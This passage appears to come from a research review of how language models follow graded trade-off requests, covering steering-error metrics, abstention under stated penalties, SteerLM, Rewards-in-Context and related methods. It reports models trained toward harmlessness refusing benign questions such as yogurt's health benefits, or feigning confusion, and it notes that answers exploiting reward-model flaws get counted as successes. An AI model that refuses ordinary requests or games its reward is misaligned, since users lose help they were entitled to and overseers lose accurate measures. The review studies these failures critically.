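The full range of reading difficulty on Chang and colleagues' scale covers about ten US school grades. The user in this example asked for a text four grades harder and got one that was three grades harder and also much more formal. A tau computed on reading difficulty alone would not reflect the change in formality.

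Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes, so it depends on the direction of the change, not its size. If the model had changed formality by 0.01 and nothing else, orthogonality would be 1, its maximum. If it had made the text easier to read and left formality alone, orthogonality would be 0, even though the model would have done the opposite of what the user wanted. Copying the original unchanged also avoids side effects, and Chang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B did so for 13% of the prompts in one test. When they trained that model to minimise orthogonality alone, orthogonality fell to 0.03 but miscalibration rose to 1.46, which is worse than leaving the text unchanged, so neither measure is enough on its own. Both can also improve while the typical steering error does not, because they have different denominators.

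The choice of test requests also matters, because a model could do well on typical requests by learning which properties usually go together. Real chat logs, for example, contain many requests to make a text longer and more formal but few to make it shorter and more formal. Chang and colleagues therefore spread their goals evenly over the possible changes, with 64 texts and 32 goals for each text.

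The prompts describe the requested changes in words rather than numbers, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier in between. To avoid penalizing the model for vague wording, the researchers round the goals and results into the same bands before computing the error. The test can therefore detect a large overshoot, but it can't show whether a model distinguishes a request for 60% from one for 70%.

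Measuring steering error requires a goal, so the framework applies directly to target levels, such as the 1-to-5 tags of Guo and colleagues. For preference weights, an evaluator would first have to choose a target outcome, such as a specialist's scores at those weights. The idea of a side effect is easier to apply to weights. Someone who moves them from 50/50 to 80/20 could reasonably object if the answers also became half as long.

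### Reaching a range and hitting a request

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple, separate three properties that people easily run together. An output is reachable if some input produces it from a given starting point, such as the opening of a conversation. A model is controllable over a range if every output in the range is reachable from every starting point, or in practice from at least 90% of them. It is calibrated if the output matches the request. (Their "controllable" is narrower than the general sense of controllability, which includes following the request.)

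They estimate the controllable range by sampling. For a score between 0 and 1, they divide the scale into $N$ bins, send the model randomly chosen requests, and record which bins the outputs fall into. Suppose some bin receives at least a fraction $p$ of the outputs in the long run. The chance that $m$ samples all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing any of up to $N$ such bins is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping that below $\delta$ gives their first theorem:

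$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, the formula gives 104 samples. In a check where the theorem also required 104, Cheng and colleagues found that about 40 would have been enough, so the bound is moderately conservative. The bound requires no assumptions about how the model works.

A second theorem covers the starting points. The evaluator repeats the sampling from $k$ of them and keeps only the bins that turned up every time. To limit the error from bins that fewer than a share $1-\alpha$ of starting points can reach, $k$ must satisfy

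$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta_C$ the risk of exceeding it. At their settings ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and an overall risk of 0.05), this means at least 57 starting points. Each one also needs more than 104 samples, because the risks add up. For ten bins the formulas come to roughly 12,000 conversations, which is affordable for one property but grows quickly if someone wants a fine grid over several.

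The guarantee is that if a level of formality never appears in a large enough sample, we can be confident that the model seldom produces it under that mix of requests. It doesn't establish whether the model produces that level when asked. Cheng and colleagues asked two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, for images with a stated percentage of colour saturation. The outputs covered the whole range, but their saturation had a correlation below 0.1 with the requested percentage. By contrast, SmolLM3-3B, a small language model, usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but didn't count as controllable because its success depended on how the conversation began.

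They therefore report calibration separately, with three figures for each starting point. Spearman's correlation measures whether the output rises with the request, Pearson's correlation measures whether it rises linearly, and the mean absolute error measures how far it is from the requested value. The error is the strictest measure, but it has to be compared with a baseline. If requests are uniform between 0 and 1, outputs drawn at random have an average error of 0.33, as Cheng and colleagues note. A model that always wrote at 0.5 would have an average error of 0.25, which is about what they measured on formality for the largest Qwen3 model they tried.

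The guarantee also holds only for the chosen requests, starting points and scorer, and the practitioner would have to repeat the sampling after changing any of them. For a conditioned model, a certificate obtained on Reddit posts with one faithfulness scorer would not cover news articles or another scorer. Cheng and colleagues state this limit, and it applies at least as much to the measures without a guarantee.

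### Who grades the answers

All the measures so far depend on the scores being accurate. In most experiments on preference weights, the scores come from the same reward models that trained the system. He and colleagues concede that human evaluation would be stronger evidence, but defend reward models as a substitute because they learn from human choices. Reusing the same reward models does test whether the system learned what its training rewarded, but responses that exploit a flaw in a reward model also count as successes.

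Lee and colleagues found that, at settings that favoured harmlessness, models trained on HH-RLHF refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training scored these refusals positively, while one not used in training scored them negatively. Under the training reward model, a model that refuses more as the harmlessness weight rises would count as obedient and could earn a tau of 1, even though it would seem broken to a user who asked about yogurt.

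Chang and colleagues chose fixed rules so that an error in the result could not be an error in the scorer. Their reading-difficulty score, for example, is the Flesch–Kincaid grade:

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Anyone can check the calculation, but the formula ignores meaning, so a model could score well by returning an unrelated text full of long words. To catch this, Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B judge whether each rewrite kept the original's subject. A person then reviewed every rewrite the judge flagged and a sample of 16 it passed. The filtering removed at most six outputs in any test, so off-topic rewrites were rare. They could become more common in a model trained directly on the formula.

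They also asked the same model which of two versions was harder to read, more formal, more verbose or more varied in vocabulary. Its choices matched the rules on 84% of pairs for length, 73% for formality and for reading difficulty, and 67% for vocabulary, where guessing would give about 50%. Part of the disagreement on length may come from the question, since "verbose" doesn't quite mean "long". Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably do better. However, these comparisons test only whether the judge gets the direction right. A judge that gets it wrong for a quarter of the pairs can show that a model moves the right way on average, but would struggle to tell a 60/40 answer from a 70/30 one.

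People have the same difficulty. On the assistant datasets, two people choose the same answer only a little over 60% of the time, so a human test of small changes in the weights would need a great many comparisons. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler design. A language model rewrote a news headline in a particular style, and users then had five attempts to get the same model to produce that headline without using any of its words in the prompt. The model could certainly produce the headline, because it had just written it.

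Human raters scored their satisfaction with the result on a four-point scale and supplied an improvement rate, the share of cases in which the last attempt looked closer to the goal than the first. The five models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did poorly on both measures. This design comes closest to measuring what a user cares about, but it tests the person along with the model. A low score could mean that the model ignored a clear instruction or that the user never managed to describe the style. Stating the request as a percentage would remove much of that uncertainty, though raters would then need some shared idea of what 60% helpful looks like.

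## How well do models follow such requests without special training?

If an ordinary model already follows graded requests well, special training is a lot of work for a small gain. Researchers have tested this mostly with requests whose results they can check. Some of these requests are for changes to the style of a text, while others state the penalty for a wrong answer and let the model answer or abstain.

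### Rewriting a text to order

Chang and colleagues ran their rewriting test in 2025 on off-the-shelf models from the GPT, Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The 64 source texts were news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and summaries of television episodes. Each goal required changing three of the four scored properties by 10% to 70% of their range and keeping the fourth unchanged. In a typical prompt, they told the model to make the text longer and more formal, with less diverse language.

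Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from late 2024, had a median steering error of 0.452. Choosing the levels at random would give 0.770, so the model was clearly following the requests to some extent. But 0.452 is still a large error. A rewrite would get that score if all four properties were off by 0.23, or if only one was off by almost half its range. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did slightly better at 0.429.

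Larger models were better at changing the text by the right amount. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version, on a scale where returning the text unchanged scores 1. Chang and colleagues expect some error to remain because the prompt doesn't specify how large a change "slightly" or "much" means.

Model size helped much less with orthogonality, the measure of side effects. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median in its family, at 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested change and the actual one. A typical rewrite therefore moved about as far in unrequested directions as towards the goal.

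This figure is weaker evidence than it seems for Chang and colleagues' conclusion that even strong models cause severe side effects. When a prompt asks for three changes, orthogonality also rises if the model makes them in the wrong proportions. Suppose a user wants equal changes in difficulty, formality and length, and the model changes only the length. Its orthogonality is 0.82, even though it did not change the fourth property. For someone who wants to steer between objectives, wrong proportions are at least as serious as a side effect.

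The prompts that asked Llama 3.3 70B to change reading difficulty without mentioning formality provide cleaner evidence. When the model made a text harder to read, it also tended to make it more formal. The two scores don't have to move together, because reading difficulty depends on the length of sentences and words, while formality depends on the parts of speech. A long sentence full of pronouns and verbs, for example, can be both hard to read and informal.

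The model's median steering error was 0.404 when a prompt asked for difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when it asked for opposite directions. GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen3 models had the same weakness. This is a problem for steering because people who want an unusual trade-off have the greatest need to state it.

### Better prompts and repeated attempts

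Chang and colleagues then tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B with better prompts. Their standard prompt told the model not to change anything else about the text. Removing that instruction and adding concrete advice, such as using fewer contractions, cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, about the level of the 70B model. The instruction had probably made the model change the text too little.

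No prompt improved orthogonality much. One version used a scale from 1 to 10, which is fairly close to stating a percentage, and improved it only slightly.

Repeated attempts worked better. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N rewrites and the evaluator keeps the one closest to the goal. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median steering error of 0.404, lower than any model in the test reached with one. Each further doubling of N lowered the error by at most 0.031, so after five more doublings, at 128 attempts, it was still about 0.25 or higher.

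The small model can therefore produce rewrites that fit the request much better than its usual ones, but it rarely does. This is encouraging because training can make such rewrites more common. Chang and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to reduce the same model's error on a simpler version of the task.

Best-of-N is less useful to an ordinary user because the evaluator chose each winning answer by its exact distance from the goal, and nobody can calculate that distance for a goal like "60% helpful". A reward model could replace the fixed rules, but choosing the highest-scoring of 128 answers would also favour any that the model mistakenly scored too high.

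### Asking for formality by number

In experiments from January 2026, Cheng and colleagues prompted models to write a story with a specific formality score between 0 and 1, then scored the result with a classifier. If the score was wrong, the model received an automatic reply with the requested and achieved scores and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Each conversation had five turns. They tested SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, all small models from 2025.

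Without examples, none of the three models could cover the full range of formality within five turns, and all of them tended to produce formal text. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B followed the requested numbers most closely, with a mean error of 0.09 from a typical starting point.

The same lean towards formality appears in simpler tests. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports results for nine models prompted to write either formally or informally, with no degrees in between. On a scale of 0 to 100, they averaged 99.2 for formal text and 41.5 for informal text. They scored 15.4 for toxic text, which refusals could explain, but a model has no obvious reason to refuse to write informally.

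Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without examples. (Their paper gives the number of turns as five in one place and one in another.) Larger models covered more of the range, but accuracy mostly stopped improving at around 4 billion parameters, and the largest model still had a mean error of about 0.25.

A 4-billion-parameter model with examples and feedback did far better than a 14-billion-parameter model without examples. I suspect the examples helped mainly by showing the model the scale. The phrase "formality 0.3" doesn't specify which stories this classifier scores at 0.3, so part of the error comes from the scale being undefined. "80% harmless" has the same problem when a model hasn't been trained on what the number means.

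For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, five examples and a single turn gave a wider range than five turns of feedback without examples, while SmolLM3-3B showed the opposite pattern. After being told that a story was too formal, the models often overshot the target, even though the feedback included both the target and the story's score.

Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for a string of one to ten characters, so numbers themselves were not the obstacle.

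All of this evidence comes from older models. The newest in Chang and colleagues' test were GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen3. We found no later test of graded or numerical style requests on frontier models, and no test at all on GPT-5, its successors, or any generation of Claude or Gemini. Newer models would probably judge the size of a change better, since larger models have done so in the tests so far. There is less reason to expect them to keep the proportions right.

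### Stating the cost of a mistake

Tests of stated penalties include somewhat newer models. The prompt says that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average. That is above zero only when

$$p > t, \qquad t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%.

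This is a trade-off request. Dividing all the points by $1+L$ turns the rule into a weighted sum, with a weight of $1-t$ on giving correct answers and $t$ on avoiding wrong ones. A penalty of 3 gives weights of 25% and 75%. These two objectives have a clear unit, unlike helpfulness and harmlessness, so a model that can estimate its chance of being correct has everything it needs to follow the request.

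Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions, using an equivalent rule that gives partial credit for abstaining. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, their answers were right less often than the threshold required, so all four scored worse than if they had abstained on every question.

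Slightly older models often did not change their behavior at all. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with penalties from 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained, although "I don't know" was one of the listed choices. The most accurate model was wrong about 6% of the time, so at a penalty of 100 it would average roughly −5 points per question.

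Stating a penalty for wrong answers had more effect on harder questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions with no stated penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% certain, but GPT-4o still answered 79% of the questions. In one transcript from a test on school mathematics, DeepSeek V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number anyway.

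Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that several frontier models almost never abstained, even under extreme penalties for wrong answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B did respond to a stated threshold, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

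### The wording can matter more than the number

These results are probably mixed because models respond to how a prompt offers abstention as well as to the stated penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the two effects in tests of 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions. Some prompts included a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

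| Prompt | No scoring rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

At the 75% threshold, adding the line to the prompt raised abstention by 71 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect on abstention with the line and slightly reduced it without the line. An evaluator who tested only the 75% prompt with the line could easily have attributed the model's strong caution to the scoring rule. Moon also cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

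To test whether the models can't judge their own chances of being right, Moon gave them a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by less than four points.

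Moon then had a program, rather than the models, decide when to answer. The program read the probability that a model assigned to its own answer being correct, adjusted it using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold. Under this system, the models answered 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. So the models contained information that could be used to answer less often as the threshold rose, but the prompt had not gotten them to use it. The adjustment did not always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia dataset and applied it to another at the 75% threshold, the system scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question.

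The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested seem better at following such requests than small open models. Moon applied the same scoring rule to questions from a revised version of the same benchmark, and none of the four finished models abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%. The newest models Kalai and colleagues tested date from late 2025, and we found no tests with a stated penalty on frontier models released since.

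Training on the scoring rule helps, but a single model may still respond weakly to it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, each with a fixed penalty between 0 and 10. Abstention rates across the copies ranged from almost zero to 34%. The team also trained one model with a randomly varied penalty stated in its prompt. That model abstained more as the penalty rose, but its rate varied by only 8 percentage points, about a quarter of the range across the separate copies.

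Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on prompts with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which was not used in training, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50% threshold. After training on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But at a threshold of 75%, adding a request to reply in a few words raised the share of questions it answered from 5% to 93%.

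## Can a model learn trade-offs by imitating scored examples?

An ordinary model isn't trained to interpret instructions like "80% harmless" or "formality 0.3" precisely. Developers can train it to do so with fairly little compute by using many scored answers. They score each answer in a dataset with reward models, write the scores into the corresponding prompt, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the answer. After training, a user writes the scores they want in the same place.

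The loss is the one from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model also sees the scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$:

$$-\sum_t \log \pi\big(y_t \mid x,\; r_1(x,y), \dots, r_N(x,y),\; y_{<t}\big)$$

where $y_t$ is the next token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Bad answers become useful under this scheme. If a dataset contains a rude reply, plain fine-tuning teaches the model to be rude, but with a low score in the prompt the model learns to be rude only when someone asks for a low score.

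### SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, applied this idea to chat assistants at NVIDIA. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained a model to predict seven attributes of an answer, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, each on a scale from 0 to 9. The training data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human ratings.
2. They used this model to label more answers, including those in HH-RLHF.
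3. They fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter model on the answers, with the labels in the prompt.
4. They asked the new model for answers of the highest quality, labelled what it wrote, and fine-tuned it again on those answers and labels. They requested only combinations of labels that already occurred in the data.

GPT-4 then graded answers to 80 prompts. A model fine-tuned on Open Assistant without labels scored 79.7% as high as ChatGPT 3.5. Adding the human labels raised this to 96.2%, and better labels and more data raised it to 103.7%. The fourth step, the only one in which the model learned from its own answers, added half a point.

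These figures measure quality, and the evidence on steering is more limited. Dong and colleagues gave the model 100 provocative prompts at each of four toxicity settings and scored the replies with a toxicity classifier that runs from 0 to 1. The average scores were 0.063 at setting 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. Toxicity rose with the setting, as intended, but over half of the increase came between settings 0 and 3, and even the maximum setting produced mostly mild text.

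They also tried humour on two questions. When asked for a good way to spend a day, the model listed activities at low humour settings, and at 6 it added a joke about brushing your teeth. At 9 it answered, "By spending it with you, of course!", which is funnier but doesn't help the user plan a day.

The same team later conceded that SteerLM does not explicitly make answers match the requested attributes. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, tried to fix this with SteerLM 2.0. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from a SteerLM model based on Llama 3 70B, then gave more weight in training to the answers that best fitted the requested attributes. Two rounds of this training raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of complex instructions, from 8.17 to 8.28, but brought no clear gain on the other benchmarks. They trained for only one set of requested attributes and didn't measure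 whether the answers matched it, so we can't tell whether SteerLM 2.0 improved steering. Researchers still use the original recipe as a baseline. For example, *Steerable by Design* (2026) applies it to the small open model Pythia-2.8B.

### Rewards-in-Context

SteerLM treats each attribute as a separate setting and does not account for trade-offs between attributes. Yang and colleagues added a way to handle trade-offs in Rewards-in-Context, which they tested mainly on Llama 2 7B in 2024.

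The first stage is offline, meaning the model learns from existing answers. Yang and colleagues scored every answer in the dataset and rescaled each reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They wrote the rescaled scores into the prompt to one decimal place and fine-tuned the model on all of the examples, good and bad.

Most answers in HH-RLHF have middling scores on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and few lie near the Pareto front. The model therefore sees few examples of the answers that users want most. An online stage, in which the model writes new answers, adds some:

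1. The developers pick 20,000 prompts from the training set. For each one, they request the maximum score on every objective except one, and a random score on the remaining objective.
2. The model writes an answer, and the reward models score it.
3. A filter discards the answer if it falls below a threshold on every objective. The threshold is the score that 70% of answers fail to beat.
4. The developers fine-tune the model on the surviving answers, labelled with the scores they earned rather than the scores requested. They mix in some filtered answers from the original dataset.

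The filter is lenient because an answer needs to be in the top 30% on only one objective. A flat refusal can pass on harmlessness alone. If the two scores were unrelated, 51% of the original answers would pass. Yang and colleagues found that most of the gain from the online stage came from training on the new answers, and that the filter added only a little.

The last part turns the user's weights into scores to request. The obvious linear rule can request a worse answer than the model could give, because it turns a weight of 50% into a score halfway up the range. A user who weights two objectives equally would then be requesting mediocre scores on both.

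Yang and colleagues instead assume a shape for the front and request the point on it with the highest weighted sum. If the front is a quarter circle, the best point for weights $w$ is $w_i / \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$ on each objective. If the front is a square, the best point is always the corner, where every objective is at its maximum regardless of the user's weights. They therefore adjusted the square version by hand and use the result as their default. It requests the maximum score for any objective with at least an equal share of the weight, and the score requested for any other objective falls in proportion to its weight.

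The table gives the requested scores for two objectives, on a scale where 0 is the minimum and 1 the maximum.

| Weights | Linear rule | Quarter circle | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 80/20 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.97, 0.24) | (1, 0.40) |
| 60/40 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.83, 0.55) | (1, 0.80) |
| 50/50 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) |

The quarter circle and the default rule performed about equally well in tests, and both beat the linear rule. This is a little surprising because the two rules produce such different requests, and it suggests that the model doesn't follow the requested numbers very closely.

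With two rounds of the online stage, the method took 153 GPU hours on older V100 processors, compared with 1,477 for five specialist models. Part of the saving comes from training one model instead of several, which also reduced the compute Lee and colleagues needed for reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning also has a reputation for stability, because the model learns from fixed examples instead of maximizing a score. But the loss doesn't penalize drift from the starting model. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far and reached a very high perplexity, meaning that a language model would find its text very improbable. That version differed from the original in several ways, so the result is only weak evidence against SteerLM.

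### Requests outside the data

Under the default rule, a user who makes an ordinary 50/50 request is asking for the maximum score on both objectives. Yang and colleagues set this maximum by drawing 50,000 numbers from a normal distribution and using the largest, which is usually about 4 standard deviations above the mean. They did this because a single outlier could distort a maximum taken from the data. If the scores in the dataset were normally distributed and unrelated, about one answer in a billion would score that high on both objectives. The objectives in HH-RLHF conflict, which makes such an answer even rarer, and the dataset has only about 160,000 prompts, so the model's training examples almost certainly don't include one.

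The method still works to a degree. When Yang and colleagues trained on one reward at a time, requesting higher scores led to higher scores. With two rewards, the method produced a better front than the specialists or merged models did. The model has probably learned that a larger number means "more of this", so a request for +4 pushes its output toward a higher score rather than setting a target level.

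Putting a score in the prompt steers the model less reliably than the number suggests. In He and colleagues' tests, some outcomes came out in the wrong order. Requests for scores the model didn't see in training may also contribute to the broken outputs Gu and colleagues counted, although plain fine-tuning on the same data produced nearly as many.

In one published example, a user wants to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed the false documents to obtain. At 50/50, it gave ordinary advice about applying for a job, which neither helped with the fraud nor objected to it. With all the weight on harmlessness, it wrote, "What's a 'fake identity'? Can you explain more?" Yang and colleagues note that the model often replied as if it didn't understand at this setting. This is a poor way to be harmless, but presumably such replies scored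 well on harmlessness in the data, and the model copied them.

A model trained by imitation also learns the correlations in the data. Yang and colleagues tested two pairs of positively correlated rewards. Length and reading difficulty on Reddit summaries had a correlation of 0.35, and two similar reward models on HH-RLHF had a correlation of 0.60. In both cases the method failed to produce a clear front, and the model seemed to follow one reward and ignore the other. This hardly matters for the two similar reward models, since nobody needs to trade one against the other, but someone might want a summary that is short and technical, or long and simple. Off-the-shelf models had the same trouble with difficulty and formality, and training on scored examples does not seem to fix it.

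### Asking for a direction

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, argue that a request for specific scores can be impossible to meet. Their example is a request to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. A useful summary of the play in a few words may not exist, and a model that has learned to match scores may then respond unpredictably.

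Their method, Directional Preference Alignment, puts a direction in the prompt instead. A direction is a list of numbers $v = (v_1, \dots, v_k)$ whose squares add up to one, and it tells the model to maximise

$$R = v_1 r_1 + \dots + v_k r_k$$

$R$ is again a weighted sum, but the weights can be negative. A user who wants helpful but concise answers can ask for a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, written (0.8, −0.6). Suppose one answer scores 70 on helpfulness and 80 on verbosity, and another scores 60 and 40. At (1, 0), the first answer has the higher $R$, 70 to 60. At (0.8, −0.6), the second does, 24 to 8. Some answer always has the highest $R$, so a user can't request an impossible direction.

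Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, in rounds:

1. They drew a prompt and five random directions, from (1, 0), which ignores length, to (0.71, −0.71), which penalises verbosity as heavily as it rewards helpfulness. They left out directions that reward verbosity because answers with high helpfulness scores already tend to be long.
2. The current model wrote 16 answers for each direction.
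3. They kept the answer with the highest $R$ and threw away the other 15. This is called rejection sampling.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on the winners, with the direction in the prompt, and used the result to write the answers for the next round.

The first round needed a model that could already vary its answers, and they trained a SteerLM model for the purpose.

Over four rounds, each front was better than the last. From the first round on, the fronts also beat SteerLM and a DPO model, according to the same reward model used to pick the winners. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts, the new model still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rate answers differently. Some of the measured improvement was therefore probably specific to their reward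 model.

### Replacing the numbers with a label

Another concern is that language models are bad at reading numbers. In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that Rewards-in-Context depends on this skill, because a model has to recognize that 1.3 is closer to 1.5 than to 0.4 and act on such comparisons for several objectives at once. They replace the scores with a single label that stands for a type of user.

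Each type is a utility function, which turns an answer's scores into one measure of how much that user would like it. One function might rise steeply with humour up to a point and then depend mostly on helpfulness. Cheng and colleagues used ten of these functions, each a small neural network. They built the networks so that a higher score on any objective never lowers the utility, and trained them to differ from one another as much as possible.

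To label an answer, they compute its utility under all ten functions and rank it against the other answers in the dataset under each one. For example, an answer that scores higher than 68% of the others under function 2, and higher than a smaller share under every other function, gets label 2. They then fine-tune Llama 2 7B on the answers with these labels in the prompt, and follow this with online rounds similar to those of Rewards-in-Context. A user can state weights, which the system converts into target scores and then into a label. The user can also rate a few sample answers instead, and the system picks the function whose values best match the ratings.

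The label records which type of user would like the answer best compared with other answers, but it loses the information in the scores about how good the answer is. In the offline stage, an answer that beats 30% of the others under its best function can get the same label as one that beats 99%. Ten labels also allow at most ten settings, so requests for 60% and 65% will often select the same one.

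Cheng and colleagues tested UC-MOA with a small user study. Twelve volunteers compared its answers with those of Rewards-in-Context on five prompts that called for humour and useful content, such as an explanation of quantum computing for a 12-year-old. UC-MOA won 46 of the 60 votes. Cheng and colleagues report that this result would be very unlikely by chance, but their test treats the votes as independent, even though all twelve people judged the same five pairs of answers. A couple of lucky answers could account for much of the lead. The instructions also told participants that the study was about humour, although the votes were supposed to reflect both objectives. Most importantly, the study never varied the requested balance between the objectives, so it shows which answers people liked but doesn't test whether the model follows such a request.

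A consistency test addresses that question more directly. On the harmlessness and humour task, Cheng and colleagues prompted the model for the ninth utility function and scored its answers under all ten. The average rescaled score was 0.68 under the ninth function and between 0.49 and 0.58 under the others. We would expect this from a model that follows the prompt, but the test covers only one function on one of six tasks. The ninth function might also give the model's answers high scores whatever the prompt asks for, so it would be more convincing to request each function in turn and check that its score rises.

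UC-MOA produced better fronts than Rewards-in-Context on all six tasks and used less GPU time (11.3 hours against 20.3 on the assistant task). But UC-MOA changes both how answers are valued and how they are labelled, so this result doesn't show that numbers were the problem. When Cheng and colleagues replaced their utility functions with simple weighted sums and kept the labels, the fronts were still good but somewhat worse. A cleaner test would change only the digits in Rewards-in-Context, replacing them with arbitrary symbols.

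### Why imitation stops improving

Gupta and colleagues compared Rewards-in-Context with their own method, MO-ODPO, which trains a model on comparisons between its own answers. They used each method to train PaLM 2 XS to summarize Reddit posts, and plotted the front after one, two and three passes through the data. Rewards-in-Context had a well-spread front early on, but more training did not improve it. MO-ODPO's front started out narrow, with higher scores, and then widened. They saw a similar pattern on the assistant task.

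Gupta and colleagues suggest only briefly that the nature of supervised fine-tuning may be responsible. A formula from *HelpSteer2* makes the reason clearer. If a model imitates scored examples perfectly, the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ when asked for scores $a$ is

$$P(y \mid a, x) \;\propto\; P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

The last term is how common the answer is in the training data, and the term before it is how likely the answer is to earn the requested scores. So the model behaves as if it picked an answer at random from those in the data with the requested scores.

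Suppose that one in every hundred answers to a question scores 9 and the rest score 5. A perfect imitator asked for a 9 writes answers like the rare good one. This explains the early spread, because the model only has to learn which existing answers belong to which scores. Once it has learned this, the loss is as low as it can go. An answer that deserves a 10 may be possible, but the loss doesn't train the model to look for it. If a user asks for a 10, the formula doesn't define what the model should write, since no example has that score, and the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can make a high-scoring answer more probable even if the dataset contains nothing like it.

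Developers can add the missing search by having the model write new answers and keeping the good ones. How much this helps probably depends on how strictly they filter. Rewards-in-Context keeps roughly half of a typical dataset. Directional Preference Alignment keeps one answer in 16, and if the values of $R$ are normally distributed, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Fine-tuning on these answers raises the model's average score, and the next round starts from the improved model. This could be why Wang, Lin and colleagues saw gains in all four rounds while Gupta and colleagues saw a plateau, though the two teams used different models, data and objectives. Yang and colleagues, however, reported some improvement from their online rounds.

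However, strict selection wastes data. For every answer that Directional Preference Alignment trains on, it discards 15 that the model has already written and the reward model has already scored. Those answers could show the model what to avoid in each direction, but they go unused because the loss only trains the model to imitate the selected answers.

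## How does training on many sampled preferences work?

Reinforcement learning and DPO can learn from the bad answers that imitation discards. They also allow a simpler training method, in which a program draws random preference weights, writes them into the prompt, lets the model answer, and rewards the answer according to those weights.

Zhong and colleagues state the goal as an average over all the weights that the program might draw:

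$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[\, w \cdot J_\theta(w) \,\big]$$

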